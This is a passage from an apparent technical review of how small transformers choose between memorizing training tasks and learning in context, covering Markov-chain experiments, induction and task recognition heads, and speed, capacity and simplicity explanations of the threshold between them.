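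The map contains both a diversity threshold and a temporary ability to generalize. Park and colleagues treat the loss of this ability as the same phenomenon as the fading of in-context learning in the image experiments. However, task identification takes over here, rather than the recall of fixed labels.

Gibson and colleagues reproduced the map and described how networks move across it during training. Nearly every network first generalizes from single states. With few chains, it then memorizes from single states and gradually shifts to memorizing from pairs. With more chains, it switches abruptly to generalizing from pairs and may memorize later. They put the boundaries between these outcomes at about 94 and 7,000 chains, and could shift the lower one by changing how fast either circuit learned.

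Near the boundaries, a network's predictions resemble a mixture of strategies. Park and colleagues fitted the mixture weights to predictions on training chains only, then used the same weights to calculate the error on new chains. The calculated error rose and fell with the actual error. The weights could therefore show that generalization was about to decline, even while the training loss fell smoothly. A good fit to the outputs doesn't establish that the network contains four separate mechanisms, but Park and colleagues also found some evidence inside the network. They could reconstruct the training tables from its MLPs while it was memorizing from pairs, but not while it was generalizing from pairs.

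Changing the network's design or the data shifted the regions. Making the internal vectors four times longer raised the number of chains needed for pair-based generalization 16-fold, to 1,024. With only two states, even 2,048 chains almost never led to pair-based generalization, because each table is so easy to store. When each token encoded the latest transition as well as the state, the network skipped memorizing from single states and went straight to pairs. This suggests that it normally starts with single states because learning to assemble pairs takes time.

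### The induction head

The circuit that generalizes from pairs was already known from networks that had no opportunity to memorize. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences that each came from a new random chain, usually with two or three states. Their two-layer, attention-only networks came close to the best possible predictions.

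An ordinary induction head, like the one that copied labels in the two-layer image network, finds an earlier match and copies what came next. That isn't enough for a Markov chain, because the same state can lead to different next states. The network has to average over what followed each earlier occurrence of the current state. Edelman and colleagues call a circuit that does this a statistical induction head.

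In the example context, A B A A B A B A, it works as follows:

1. At every position, the first attention layer attends to the preceding position and copies its state into a separate part of the current position's vector. The second position, for instance, now holds "B, preceded by A".
2. At the last position, the current state is A. The second attention layer compares it with the copied states and attends to the positions preceded by A, which are the second, fourth, fifth and seventh.
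3. The states at those positions are B, A, B and B. The layer averages them, which gives B a share of 3/4.

A later part of the network turns this average into a prediction. The procedure doesn't depend on the training chains, so it works equally well on new ones.

Edelman and colleagues proved that two attention layers with one head each can perform this computation, and the attention patterns of their trained networks matched the construction in the proof. One-layer networks never learned it. When each state depended on the previous two, networks with three heads per layer learned to use single states first, then pairs, then triples. Networks with one head per layer could not progress beyond pairs.

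*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that this work assumes unlimited data and does not test what happens when the distribution of chains changes. The work explains how a transformer can generalize, but not why it would when it could also memorize.

### The task recognition head

Gibson and colleagues found a different circuit in networks that memorize from pairs. They call it a task recognition head, although it needs both attention layers and both MLPs. It starts in the same way as an induction head and then departs from it:

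1. The first attention layer again copies the preceding state to each position.
2. The first MLP converts each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, λ(previous, current).
3. The second attention layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence and averages these vectors. The average is the task vector, φ.
4. The second MLP combines φ with the current state and produces the probabilities for the next one.

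In symbols, the task vector after n states and the prediction from it are

φₙ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

prediction = ψ(sₙ, φₙ)

where sᵢ is the state at position i and ψ is the computation in the second MLP.

The example context contains the pair AB three times, BA three times and AA once, so its task vector is the average (3λ(A,B) + 3λ(B,A) + λ(A,A))/7. Chain Q produces AB and BA far more often than P does, so the second MLP can recognize this average as typical of Q and, since the current state is A, give B a probability near 0.8. That probability comes from the MLP's weights, and the context only determines which stored chain to use.

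The first MLP is essential because a linear layer could not do its job. A linear layer can only encode a pair of consecutive states as the sum of a code for the preceding state and a code for the current one. In both AAAABBBB and ABABABAB, the preceding state is A in four of the seven pairs and B in three, and the current state is A in three and B in four. The average linear code would therefore be the same for both contexts, although the first chain usually repeats its state and the second always alternates. Distinguishing them takes a code for each pair that isn't such a sum, which requires the nonlinear step in the MLP.

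The strategies based on single states use simpler circuits. In both circuits, the first attention layer averages the states in the sequence. The first MLP of the generalizing circuit turns this average directly into a prediction, and the current state has practically no effect. The memorizing circuit combines the average with the current state and uses both MLPs to recover the stored probabilities.

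### Evidence from inside the network

The attention patterns fit these descriptions. Whenever a network used pairs, its first layer attended mainly to the preceding state. The second layer's attention concentrated on positions that followed earlier occurrences of the current state in generalizing networks, but stayed spread out in memorizing networks. These patterns show where a network could get information, but not whether it uses that information.

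Gibson and colleagues therefore interrupted the connections one at a time. The residual stream is a sum of contributions from earlier components, so they could treat the network as a diagram with 23 connections. They ran it on 512 sequences, replaced one connection's contribution with its average over all the sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. Averaging removes the information that the connection carries about each particular sequence. They kept the connections that mattered most, interrupted all the others together, and then tried adding or removing single connections. After small corrections, the reduced circuits still made predictions similar to those of the full networks.

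A trace of the generalizing network showed that most of the information for the matching step unexpectedly passed through the first MLP, which an induction head doesn't need. The network still matches states and averages what followed, so the standard induction head circuit describes what the network does better than exactly how its parts are connected.

The memorizing circuit was traced in a network trained on only 32 chains. In networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, the same small set of connections was not enough, and adding single connections helped only a little. The diagram is therefore incomplete for larger sets of chains, even if its main steps still apply.

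A more direct experiment shows that the task vector controls which chain the network uses to make predictions. Gibson and colleagues ran a network trained on 128 chains on one batch of sequences and saved the output of its second attention layer. They then ran the network on sequences from other chains, replacing that layer's output with the saved vectors. The network now predicted with the transition probabilities of the chain that had supplied the vector, applied to the current state of the sequence it was processing. In the example, inserting P's task vector into a context from Q that ends in A would lower the probability of B from about 0.8 to about 0.1. The current state therefore reaches the second MLP by a different route from the task vector. Swapping the output of the first attention layer had the same effect in networks that memorize from single states.

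They also estimated how much information a task vector contains about the identity of its chain. Identifying one of K equally likely chains takes log₂ K bits, or 5 bits for 32 chains. During training, the information in the vector rose towards this maximum. The estimate relies on approximations, including normally distributed task vectors. The researchers also left out the network with 64 chains because its value fell late in training, probably as an artefact of the method. The estimate supports the result of the swap but would be weak evidence alone.

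A vector that identifies the chain might hold the pair frequencies of the context, from which the second MLP computes the chain, or it might already represent how likely each stored chain is. To find out which, Gibson and colleagues trained linear readouts to recover each kind of information from the network's vectors, and compared the results with readouts from vectors optimized to carry the other kind. When the number of chains was small enough for the length of the vector, chain identity was easier to recover from the network's vectors than from vectors optimized for pair frequencies. The network's vectors never showed a similar advantage for pair frequencies over vectors optimized for chain identity. Memorizing networks therefore seem to build vectors that distinguish their stored chains, rather than general descriptions of the context.

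### Why the induction head forms abruptly

Before an induction head forms, the loss hardly changes for a long time. Edelman and colleagues found that during this plateau their networks predicted from the frequencies of single states. The loss then fell quickly as the networks switched to using the frequencies of pairs of states.

The plateau exists because each half of the circuit is of little use without the other. Gibson and colleagues studied it in a simplified network without MLPs, trained on an unlimited number of chains. Two parameters account for most of the change: δ sets how strongly the first layer favours the preceding position, and β sets how strongly the second layer favours positions where the stored information matches the current state. If δ is zero, the first layer stores an average of all the states so far, so the second layer has no clear preceding state to match. If β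 is zero, the second layer does not use what the first has stored.

A rough calculation that replaces the data with their long-run averages suggests that the loss at first depends only on the product of β and δ. The network would then start at a flat spot, where the loss has no slope in either parameter alone, and both parameters could just as easily become negative, which is the wrong direction. In practice, both reliably become positive. A more careful calculation reveals two small statistical biases that give the loss a slope at the starting point.

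The bias on δ arises because a random chain with ten states returns to the state it was in two steps earlier about 10.8% of the time on average, slightly more than the 10% expected by chance. The excess comes from chains that tend to stay in the same state. If a state repeats with probability p, it repeats twice in a row with probability p², and the average of p² over random chains is larger than the square of the average p. The state before the current one is therefore a slightly better guess for the next state than a random earlier one, so attending to it in the first layer slightly improves the prediction. This improvement comes from a path that feeds the first layer's output directly into the prediction. It doesn't depend on matching, and the finished circuit doesn't use this path.

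The bias on β comes from the blurred averages that the first layer stores at the start of training. The average at position i includes the immediately preceding state with a weight of 1/i, so the current state is slightly overrepresented in the averages at positions where one of its likely successors occurs. Attending to positions whose averages contain more of the current state therefore slightly improves the prediction, even before the first layer has learned to single out the preceding state.

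Close to the plateau, the two parameters grow at the rates

dβ/dt ≈ I × H / 3N

dδ/dt ≈ F / 3N

where N is the length of the sequence and t is training time. F is the total excess chance of return over all states, about 0.08 for ten states. I is a positive constant that depends on how the chains are distributed. H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which adds up the small contributions from all the positions and is about ln N + 0.58. The factor of 1/3 appears because, on the plateau, the prediction gives equal weight to three paths through the network.

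Both parameters grow steadily, but attention depends on them exponentially. By the formula for the first layer, raising δ from 0 to 1 increases the hundredth position's attention to its predecessor from 1% to 3%, while raising δ from 3 to 5 increases that attention from 17% to 60%. The better the first layer isolates the preceding state, the more the second layer gains from matching it. The calculated loss is almost flat around the starting point and falls steeply once β and δ are around 1. Steady growth in the parameters therefore leads to a sudden drop in the loss, without any rare event to trigger it.

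Gibson and colleagues tested the role of the return bias by redrawing the second-to-last state in every sequence, which removes the tendency to return but leaves the longer-range patterns intact. The theory predicts that β will still grow in proportion to training time, while δ will grow with the square of training time, because only the growth of β now drives δ. Simulations of the simplified network matched these predictions.

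The theory also predicts how long the plateau lasts. Since β grows faster than δ, at a rate proportional to H/N, the time until the induction head forms should be proportional to N / log N. Increasing the number of states from 256 to 1,024 should therefore multiply the time by about 3.2, not 4. If the network learns to predict after every state, not just the last, the time should be proportional to N / (log N)², and the same increase should multiply it by about 2.6.

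Measurements confirmed the N / log N rule in the simplified network and in a two-layer transformer that had no first MLP, used learned biases for relative position, and was trained with ordinary gradient descent. The rule for prediction at every position also roughly held under similar training. With AdamW, a widely used optimizer that rescales each update, the formation time became almost independent of sequence length when the network predicted at every position. The rule also failed with rotary embeddings, which encode position by rotating the vectors that attention compares. The main network in the circuit experiments uses both AdamW and rotary embeddings, so the scaling law does not cover it, even though its induction head forms just as abruptly.

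Edelman and colleagues had reached a similar explanation with a different simplified model. In their calculation, the first update pushes the second layer towards matching but gives the first layer almost no signal about which position to attend to, so the first layer can learn its part only afterwards. The calculation also predicts that the first layer will temporarily favour positions three, five or seven steps back before it settles on the preceding position, even though those earlier positions don't help in the final solution. Full transformers showed the same pattern shortly before the loss dropped. The paper's evidence that the second layer learns first is less clear in full transformers than in the simplified model.

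They also found that a partial solution can slow a network's learning. When they trained networks on chains whose state frequencies carried no useful information, the long plateau disappeared and the networks learned to use pairs sooner, even when tested on the original chains. This is consistent with the finding of Gibson and colleagues that a path outside the final circuit helps δ to grow. A path can push the first layer in the right direction and still slow further progress, because the frequencies it computes already lower the loss enough to have that effect.

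### One circuit can serve either behaviour

The task recognition head normally memorizes, but it can also generalize. Gibson and colleagues built a minimal network with only the head's essential steps. One MLP encodes pairs, the network averages the encodings over the sequence, and a second MLP decodes the average. The network has no matching step, so it cannot form an induction head. When trained on a very large number of chains, with a task vector of at least about 100 numbers, it came close to the best possible generalizing predictor on both training and new chains.

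The size matters because ten states form 100 possible pairs. A vector that long can hold the frequency of each pair separately, which amounts to a complete transition table for the context. For A B A A B A B A, the frequencies are 1/7 for AA, 3/7 for AB, 3/7 for BA and 0 for BB. The current state is A, so the decoder can divide the frequency of AB, 3/7, by the total for pairs that start with A, 4/7, to get a probability of 3/4 that B comes next. This is the same estimate that an induction head produces, but the decoder gets it without searching for earlier occurrences of A.

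A large task vector does not guarantee generalization, though, because the number of training chains determined how the network used the space. When trained on few chains, the same network memorized them even when its vector had room for a full table. A full transformer behaved similarly when the researchers forced its second attention layer to attend evenly to every position, which prevents an induction head from forming. Once its internal vectors had about 100 numbers, all four strategies appeared again, including generalization from pairs.

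A task vector inside a network is therefore not enough to show that the network has memorized its tasks. A layer that matches and copies doesn't always mean that a network can learn new tasks either, since constrained recall in the image experiments used the same second-layer heads as in-context learning.

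## Speed and capacity as explanations of the boundary

The circuits show how a network memorizes or generalizes, but not why the number of training tasks determines which it does. One explanation is that a network of a given size has the capacity to store only so many tasks, and beyond that number it has to use a general method. Another is that the two circuits form at different speeds. Memorizing takes longer when there are more tasks, while a circuit that works for any task forms in about the same time however many there are. Whichever circuit forms first removes most of the error that would have trained the other.

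Both explanations predict that networks memorize when training tasks are few and generalize when they are many, but they disagree about what moves the boundary. If capacity sets the boundary, it should depend on the network's size and not on how fast its parts learn, and a network trained on more tasks than that should never memorize them. If speed sets the boundary, slowing one circuit should move it even when the network's size stays the same, and a network trained on more tasks may still memorize them later. Markov-chain models provide evidence for both explanations, at two boundaries whose task counts differ by a factor of more than 70.

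### A copying circuit that forms suddenly

*The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (Reddy, 2024) suggested the speed explanation after simplifying the image experiments of Chan, Santoro and colleagues. Each class was a random vector of 63 numbers, and each item was a slightly noisy copy of its class's vector. A sequence had eight labelled items and then a target from the same class as at least one of them. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer MLP that chose among 32 labels. As in the image experiments, the network could label the target by recalling its class's label or by copying the label from the context.

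This small network reproduced the main effects of the training data. It learned in context more when there were more classes, more variation within each class or more items from the target's class in the context. Reddy proposed that the network learns to recall and to copy independently, at different rates, until the loss is close to zero. More classes or more variation make recall slower to learn, and more matching items make copying faster to learn. Once copying works, little error remains, so recall stops improving.

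Two further results suggest that limited capacity did not cause the trade-off. When the context no longer reliably contained an item from the target's class, the same network learned to recall the labels perfectly. It therefore had enough capacity to memorize those classes, even though it learned to copy when the context made copying possible. It also learned both solutions at once when some training sequences required copying and others required recall.

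The copying circuit in these experiments was an induction head, and it formed abruptly after a slow phase in which the network learned only to guess one of the eight labels in the context. In Reddy's simplified model of the circuit, the target's attention to the correct label is

e^y / (e^y + 2N), with y = β × e^(β₁) / (e^(β₁) + N)

where N is the number of pairs, β₁ sets how strongly the first layer attends to the preceding token, and β sets how strongly the second layer matches items. With eight pairs and both parameters at zero, the correct label gets 6% of the attention. Raising β₁ alone to 5 changes nothing, and raising β alone to 5 gives 10%, but raising both gives 88%. Copying therefore contributes little for a long time, which leaves recall free to develop.

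In-context learning never faded in these runs. Reddy suggested that larger networks might slowly memorize the training data and lose it that way.

### Two sub-circuits linked by the remaining error

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, turned this idea into a theory with numerical predictions. Their network has one attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP. Before training, they drew K random items and gave each a label of +1 or −1. Each sequence lists 100 of these items with their labels, then repeats one item as the target. K is the number of item-label pairs, and memorizing means recalling an item's label, whereas in regression it means identifying the task.

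With far fewer than 10,000 pairs, the network recalled labels and did not learn in context, while with far more it learned in context and showed no recall.

To explain this boundary, Nguyen and Reddy assumed that the MLP handles recall and the attention layer handles copying, and that each produces a score. The two scores simply add up:

P(label is +1) = σ(z_recall + z_copy)

The logistic function σ turns the total into a probability. Copying depends on two numbers: β sets how strongly attention favours items that match the target, and w sets how much the attended label counts. Early in training, they grow at the rates

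dw/dt = (c₁/N) × (e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) × w × e^β

where N is the number of pairs in the context. The quantity c₁ is the average probability that recall alone gives to the wrong label. It starts at 1/2 and falls towards zero as the MLP memorizes. The quantity c₂ lies between 0 and 1 and also depends only on the MLP.

The two sub-circuits are thus nearly independent. Recall slows copying mainly by reducing the error left to correct, and copying has almost no effect on recall until the copying circuit is complete. Nguyen and Reddy tested this separation by checking the theory's predictions on the full network, where the MLP also processes the output of attention. They did not derive it from that network.

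### From memorization time to a threshold

If the MLP never memorized anything, c₁ would stay at 1/2. Up to a constant that depends on the training settings, the copying circuit would then form after a time of

t = N × √(2π) × e^(−β₀)

where β₀ is the value of β at the start. Memorization reduces c₁ and slows this process. The total learning time available to the copying circuit, converted to time at full speed, is

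T(K) = 2 × ∫ c₁ dt

over the whole of training. The circuit forms only if T(K) is greater than t.

This inequality covers both explanations. If the MLP cannot store all K pairs, c₁ never reaches zero, T(K) is infinite, and the copying circuit always forms eventually, so capacity sets the boundary. If the MLP can store them all and does so fast enough, T(K) is finite and the boundary depends on which circuit is quicker.

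Nguyen and Reddy measured T(K) by training the MLP alone on between 500 and 50,000 pairs. T(K) was finite across this range and grew as K^0.7, so doubling the number of pairs multiplied it by about 1.6. The boundary near 10,000 pairs is well inside the range, so by this measure the network generalizes there even though it could have memorized the pairs.

Setting K^0.7 in proportion to t gives the threshold:

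K\* ∝ N^(1/0.7) × e^(−β₀/0.7)

The threshold should therefore grow as the context length to the power 1.43. In the full one-layer network, the measured power was 1.41, so doubling the context multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. This growth is hard to explain by capacity, because a longer context does not give the MLP more room to store labels.

Another test changed only the balance of labels in the context. In ordinary sequences, one label is usually a little more common by chance, and the target is slightly more likely to have that label, which pushes w in the right direction. When every context had exactly 50 labels of each kind, this push disappeared. Many more runs then failed to learn in context, and the threshold rose considerably, even though the network had just as many pairs to memorize as before.

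### Differences between runs, and fading

The time the copying circuit takes to form depends exponentially on β₀, which varies randomly from run to run. If β₀ is lower by 0.2, the circuit takes 22% longer to form and the threshold rises by about a third. Near the threshold, the random starting weights can therefore decide the outcome. The theory also predicts few late successes, because the copying circuit learns ever more slowly as recall improves. Nguyen and Reddy found this pattern when they trained about 250 networks on 9,666 pairs. The networks either learned in context fairly early or had not done so when training ended, after about 450,000 steps. Kirsch and colleagues had seen a similar split in their experiments.

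The same theory gives a condition for fading. After the copying circuit has formed, the loss is approximately

c₃ × e^(−w) + λw²/2

where λ is the strength of an L2 penalty on w. The factor c₃ starts near 1 and falls as the MLP memorizes. Memorization is now very slow, because copying has reduced the remaining error by a factor of e^(−w), but it does not stop. Without the penalty, w keeps growing and in-context learning lasts. With it, w settles where w × e^w = c₃/λ, and this value falls as c₃ does.

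For λ = 0.001, the formula gives w = 5.2 at c₃ = 1, 3.4 at c₃ = 0.1 and 0.6 at c₃ = 0.001. With these values of w, copying alone would give the correct label probabilities of 99.5%, 97% and 64%, respectively. In-context learning therefore fades when memorization has reduced c₃ to about the size of the penalty.

In the full network, in-context learning faded when the penalty was heavier on the attention layer than on the MLP. This is compatible with weight-decay tests by Singh and colleagues, where only a penalty outside the attention layers reduced the fading. A penalty on the whole network affects both circuits, so the theory makes no simple prediction for that case.

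The fading runs also tested the assumption that the two scores add together. The recall test leaves the target out of the context, so a network that still relies on copying will copy an unrelated label, which is wrong half the time. The theory then predicts that the recall loss is −½ times the natural logarithm of the loss on the in-context test. For example, an in-context loss of 0.01 implies a recall loss of 2.3. The measured losses closely matched this prediction.

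These tests strongly support speed as the explanation in a one-layer network that memorizes labels. Nguyen and Reddy do not rule out capacity limits in other settings. They note that larger models may contain many sub-circuits and that natural tasks may not separate memorization from generalization as cleanly.

### Why an early lead grows

Gibson and colleagues applied the speed explanation to Markov chains, where memorizing means storing whole tasks. They described the competition with a gate between two circuits, a and b:

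π = θπₐ + (1 − θ)π_b

Here πₐ and π_b are the probabilities that the circuits give to the correct next state, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on circuit a. The loss is −log π. Gradient descent therefore changes θ in proportion to

(πₐ − π_b) / π

so the gate shifts towards whichever circuit currently predicts better. The gate also scales the training signal that reaches each circuit, by θ/π for a and by (1 − θ)/π for b.

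Suppose πₐ is 0.3, π_b is 0.2 and the gate θ starts at 0.5. Both circuits receive a signal scaled by 2. Because a is slightly better, θ rises. When θ reaches 0.9, the factor is 3.1 for a and 0.34 for b, even if neither circuit has improved. Circuit a now learns from a signal nine times as strong as b's, which widens its lead and moves the gate further. Circuit b may therefore fall behind even if it would have predicted better after full training.

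Chan, Chen and colleagues used a gate of the same form to ask which predictor should get more weight, given each one's error. In the Markov-chain account, the gate also affects how well each predictor learns, so the order in which they develop matters. The argument assumes that the gate adjusts faster than the circuits. It is an intuition about the transformer, which has no single gate of this kind, but it leads to testable predictions. It also allows a later reversal, because circuit b still receives a weak signal while θ is below 1.

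### Moving the boundary at 94 chains

The lower boundary in the Markov-chain experiments, which Gibson and colleagues call K₁\*, separates networks that go straight to memorizing from those that first form an induction head. They estimated it at about 94 chains by searching for the number at which the second layer's matching of states first exceeded a set level during 10,000 training steps.

They then trained 64 networks, each with different starting weights, on the same 94 chains. The networks split into two groups, as the one-layer networks had. Some formed an induction head early, and the others had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

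To test whether speed sets this boundary, the researchers changed the learning rate of one circuit at a time. They first slowed the induction head by reducing the gradient on the first layer's attention to the preceding state to a tenth. This did not change how the network computed its predictions. It also did not affect learning in the competing circuit, which here memorizes from the frequencies of single states and does not need attention to the preceding state. The boundary roughly doubled, even though the researchers extended training to allow for the slower learning.

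In the other experiment, the second MLP received a learned vector identifying the chain that generated each sequence, which sped up memorization. This raised the boundary about tenfold but had no visible effect on how fast the induction head formed in networks trained on many chains.

Slowing the induction head is clearer evidence against a pure capacity account than supplying the identity of the chain. It doesn't change the network's layers, its number of weights or the chains it has to store. If networks generalized beyond 94 chains because they had run out of capacity, a smaller gradient on one attention pattern would not let them memorize about twice as many. Supplying the chain's identity makes memorization faster, but it also means the network doesn't have to identify the chain itself, which could free some capacity for storing transition probabilities.

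There is also more direct evidence that the network has not reached its capacity at this boundary. Networks trained on several hundred chains first generalize and later memorize, although their size stays the same.

Park and colleagues found that longer internal vectors raise this boundary. This looks like an effect of capacity, but a larger network may also memorize a given set of chains faster. Changing the size of a network therefore separates the two explanations less cleanly than changing a gradient does.

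### A limit on stored chains

Above 94 chains, a network generalizes first, and the question becomes how long it takes to memorize. Gibson and colleagues measured the delay from the sudden formation of the induction head until the training loss fell below that of the best generalizing predictor, which is impossible without some memorization. The delay grew with the number of chains K, approximately as

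delay ∝ 1 / (K₂\* − K)²

with K₂\* at about 7,000. At 1,000 chains, K is 6,000 below this limit, and at 4,000 chains it is 3,000 below. The delay at 4,000 is therefore about (6,000/3,000)² = 4 times as long as at 1,000. At 6,000 chains it would be 36 times as long, and at 7,000 it would be infinite. The full fit includes an additional linear term, so these ratios describe only the part that diverges.

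A different measurement puts the limit at about 5,000 chains. For each training chain, the researchers compared the network's loss with that of the best generalizing predictor, and counted the chain as memorized if the network's loss was lower by more than 0.001. They needed this margin because networks trained on an unlimited number of chains, which cannot have memorized any, also differ from the predictor by about that much. With more than about 256 chains, networks memorized only some of them, and the share fell as the number of chains rose. The estimate of 5,000 comes from extending this trend in a straight line until the share reaches zero.

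The partial memorization suggests that the network runs short of capacity well before it stops memorizing altogether. To find out which part limits capacity, Gibson and colleagues used their minimal version of the task recognition head, which has one MLP as the encoder and another as the decoder. This model cannot form an induction head, so they could look for the number of chains at which memorizing no longer gave it a lower training loss than the best generalizing predictor.

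Adding a hidden layer to the decoder raised this number from around 100 to between 1,000 and 10,000, while adding one to the encoder made almost no difference. The number also grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, as long as the vector had fewer than the 100 entries needed for a full transition table. The main limit therefore seems to be turning a task vector into the right transition probabilities, which is harder than encoding the pairs.

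Experiments with the minimal network identify an important limit, but they do not fully separate capacity from speed. Each training run lasted 400,000 steps, so a decoder that needs much longer to memorize would look the same as one that cannot memorize at all. The minimal network's standard decoder also has two hidden layers, compared with one in the full transformer, so its numbers do not apply directly to the transformer.

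### Three regimes

The two boundaries divide networks of this design into three regimes. Networks in all three regimes first predict from the frequencies of single states, so "generalize" in the table refers to the induction head.

| Number of chains | Course of training | What decides it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorize at once | Memorization is faster and also reaches a lower loss | Observed, with tests of speed |
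| About 94 to 7,000 | Generalize, then memorize | The induction head forms first, but memorization reaches a lower loss | Observed up to part of the range |
| Above about 7,000 | Generalize throughout | The network cannot store the chains well enough to gain from memorizing | Extrapolated |

The evidence for the third regime relies on extrapolation, since both estimates of the upper boundary extend trends from smaller numbers of chains. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that the regime is hard to detect, because the training loss keeps falling slowly and a network might still memorize if trained for long enough. In any practical run, a delay before memorization that grows very steeply but stays finite would look similar to never memorizing.

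*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* describes a solvable model with the middle regime. The paper calls memorization "specialisation", and the model's tasks are hidden topics that generate documents.

According to *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), when the number of topics is above a threshold, the in-context solution appears first and later gives way to the specialized solution. The in-context solution lasts longer when there are more topics. Generalization that lasts a long time may therefore still be temporary.

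Raventós and colleagues defined their threshold for regression by whether extra training data moves a model towards ridge regression or away from it. A network in the middle regime, between the two boundaries, would first move towards ridge regression and later away from it. Their threshold is therefore closer in meaning to the upper boundary than to the lower one, or it may mark the number of tasks above which memorization would begin only after the training run ends.

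Raventós and colleagues' tests of model size fit a mixture of the speed and capacity explanations. Longer internal vectors raised the threshold in the small model, as expected if capacity is the limit, but made no difference in the main model, where time may have been the tighter constraint. The researchers did not slow down or speed up either solution separately, so their experiments cannot show which explanation applies to regression.

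## Simplicity as an explanation of the boundary

Speed and capacity explain why a network might fail to memorize its training tasks, but not why it generalizes so well. A network that hasn't stored its tasks could predict in many ways, yet in regression it ends up close to ridge regression, the best method for tasks it has never seen. Three accounts explain this by arguing that training reaches simpler predictors first, and that the generalizing predictor is usually simpler than the memorizing one. One measures simplicity by the length of a computer program, another by how precisely training has to set the weights, and the third by the degree of a polynomial. All three also suggest that a network with enough capacity would eventually memorize any finite set of tasks, so generalization above the threshold may be only a long delay before memorization.

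### The length of a program

Wurgaft and colleagues describe a trained transformer as a weighted average of the memorizing predictor m and the generalizing predictor g:

prediction = p × m + (1 − p) × g

The weight p depends on the number of training tasks and the length of training:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = γ × t^(1 − α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_m^β − K_g^β)

Here t is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the generalizing predictor's loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's. K_m and K_g are the complexities, in bits, of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. The parameters α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

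The formula applies Bayes' rule to the two predictors instead of to tasks. The complexity term is the prior, which favours simpler predictors before training starts. With β = 1, each extra bit of complexity would halve a predictor's prior probability. That penalty was far too harsh, so the fitted β makes it milder. The loss term is the evidence from training. For an ideal Bayesian learner, this evidence would grow in proportion to the number of training sequences. A network learns less from each further step, and the exponent 1 − α accounts for this. If α were 0.5, four times as much training would provide only twice the evidence.

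Early in training there is little evidence, so the simpler predictor dominates. As evidence accumulates, the predictor with the lower loss takes over. This happens when the two terms are equal, at

t\* = [ln 2 × (K_m^β − K_g^β) / (γ × ΔL)]^(1 / (1 − α))

Adding tasks delays the change in two ways. The memorizing program has to contain every task, so K_m grows, while a program for ridge regression stays the same. The two predictors also become more alike, so ΔL shrinks. With α = 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty and halving ΔL would make the change take 16 times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore predict that the time to memorization grows faster than the number of tasks.

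A predictor's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. No algorithm can calculate this length in general, so the researchers estimated it. They wrote each predictor in Python, removed comments and extra spaces, and added any data it needs, such as the stored tasks. They then compressed the result with four standard methods and used the smallest compressed size as their estimate.

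### How well the formula fits

The researchers tested the formula on linear regression, on a classification problem modelled on Nguyen and Reddy's, and on a simpler problem about urns. In the urn problem, each task is an urn containing several types of ball in fixed proportions, and the network predicts the next draw from the previous ones. The memorizing predictor infers which training urn the draws came from, while the generalizing predictor estimates the proportions from the counts of each type drawn.

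They trained transformers on 4 to 4,096 tasks and varied the context length, the dimension and the width of the MLPs. This gave 72 maps of behaviour by number of tasks and training time. They fitted the three numbers for each map on 80% of its points and tested on the rest. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' regression predictions. It did about as well on urns and slightly worse on classification. Park and colleagues had also described their networks as mixtures of strategies, but they fitted new weights at every point of the map, which is a much easier test than predicting the weights for a whole map from three numbers.

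The predicted time to memorization was also partly correct. The training runs used to look for the change at larger numbers of urns lasted 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512, with a gradually decreasing learning rate. The time grew faster than the number of urns, as expected, but the last two changes observed came later than the formula predicted.

The fit is weaker evidence about why networks prefer one predictor. The length of a Python program may not reflect how hard it is for a transformer to carry out. In three of the classification maps, the transformers strongly favored memorizing small sets of items, although the two programs had about the same compressed length. To get a good fit there, Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the estimated size of the generalizing program by five. In other maps, wider MLPs memorized more, and the fitted β fell as the width grew. The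 formula can describe this as a weaker preference for simplicity, but didn't predict it, and greater capacity or faster memorization would have the same effect.

### Two places for a prior

The formula is also relevant to the dispute over whether in-context learning is Bayesian. Raventós and colleagues called in-context learning above the threshold non-Bayesian because their transformers didn't use the training tasks as their prior.

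Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the answer depends on the assumptions. They add a second prior, over the predictors. Each predictor does Bayesian inference about the task within a sequence, and training resembles Bayesian inference about which predictor to use. A learner that favours simple predictors and has limited evidence should give most of its weight to ridge regression, even though dMMSE has a lower training loss. Its behaviour can be optimal under those assumptions without minimizing the training loss.

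This reply uses "Bayesian" loosely, because the theory discounts evidence at a rate fitted to each setting. Wurgaft and colleagues themselves call in-context learning only approximately Bayesian, given inefficient use of data and a preference for simplicity.

The weight p is also the same for every context. A fully Bayesian mixture would instead shift weight from the memorizing predictor to the generalizing one when a context clearly comes from a task outside the training set. The researchers fitted the formula only to sequences from training tasks, where this updating would matter least, and they say the formula needs to be extended to new tasks.

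### How precisely training has to set the weights

A measure of complexity taken from the network itself avoids the problem with Python programs. Carroll and colleagues use the local learning coefficient, which estimates how many of a network's parameters effectively matter at a given solution. They move the trained weights at random, keeping them near their original values, and measure the average rise in loss. The coefficient is low if many combinations of weights can change with little rise in loss, and high if the solution works only with quite precise weights.

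The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian inference for models such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. After n training examples, Bayesian inference approximately favours the solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × ln n

where λ is the local learning coefficient. The loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so accuracy eventually matters more. Suppose that one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a coefficient 20 lower. The simpler solution wins until n is about 20,000. If the difference in loss is only 0.005, it wins until about 43,000.

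Carroll and colleagues tested this idea on the regression problem, using a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights. The final models behaved like dMMSE with up to 128 training tasks, like ridge regression with 362 or more, and in between with 182 and 256. With 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards ridge regression's during training and then rose to dMMSE's. It was lowest after about 3,200 steps with 32 tasks and after 14,700 with 128.

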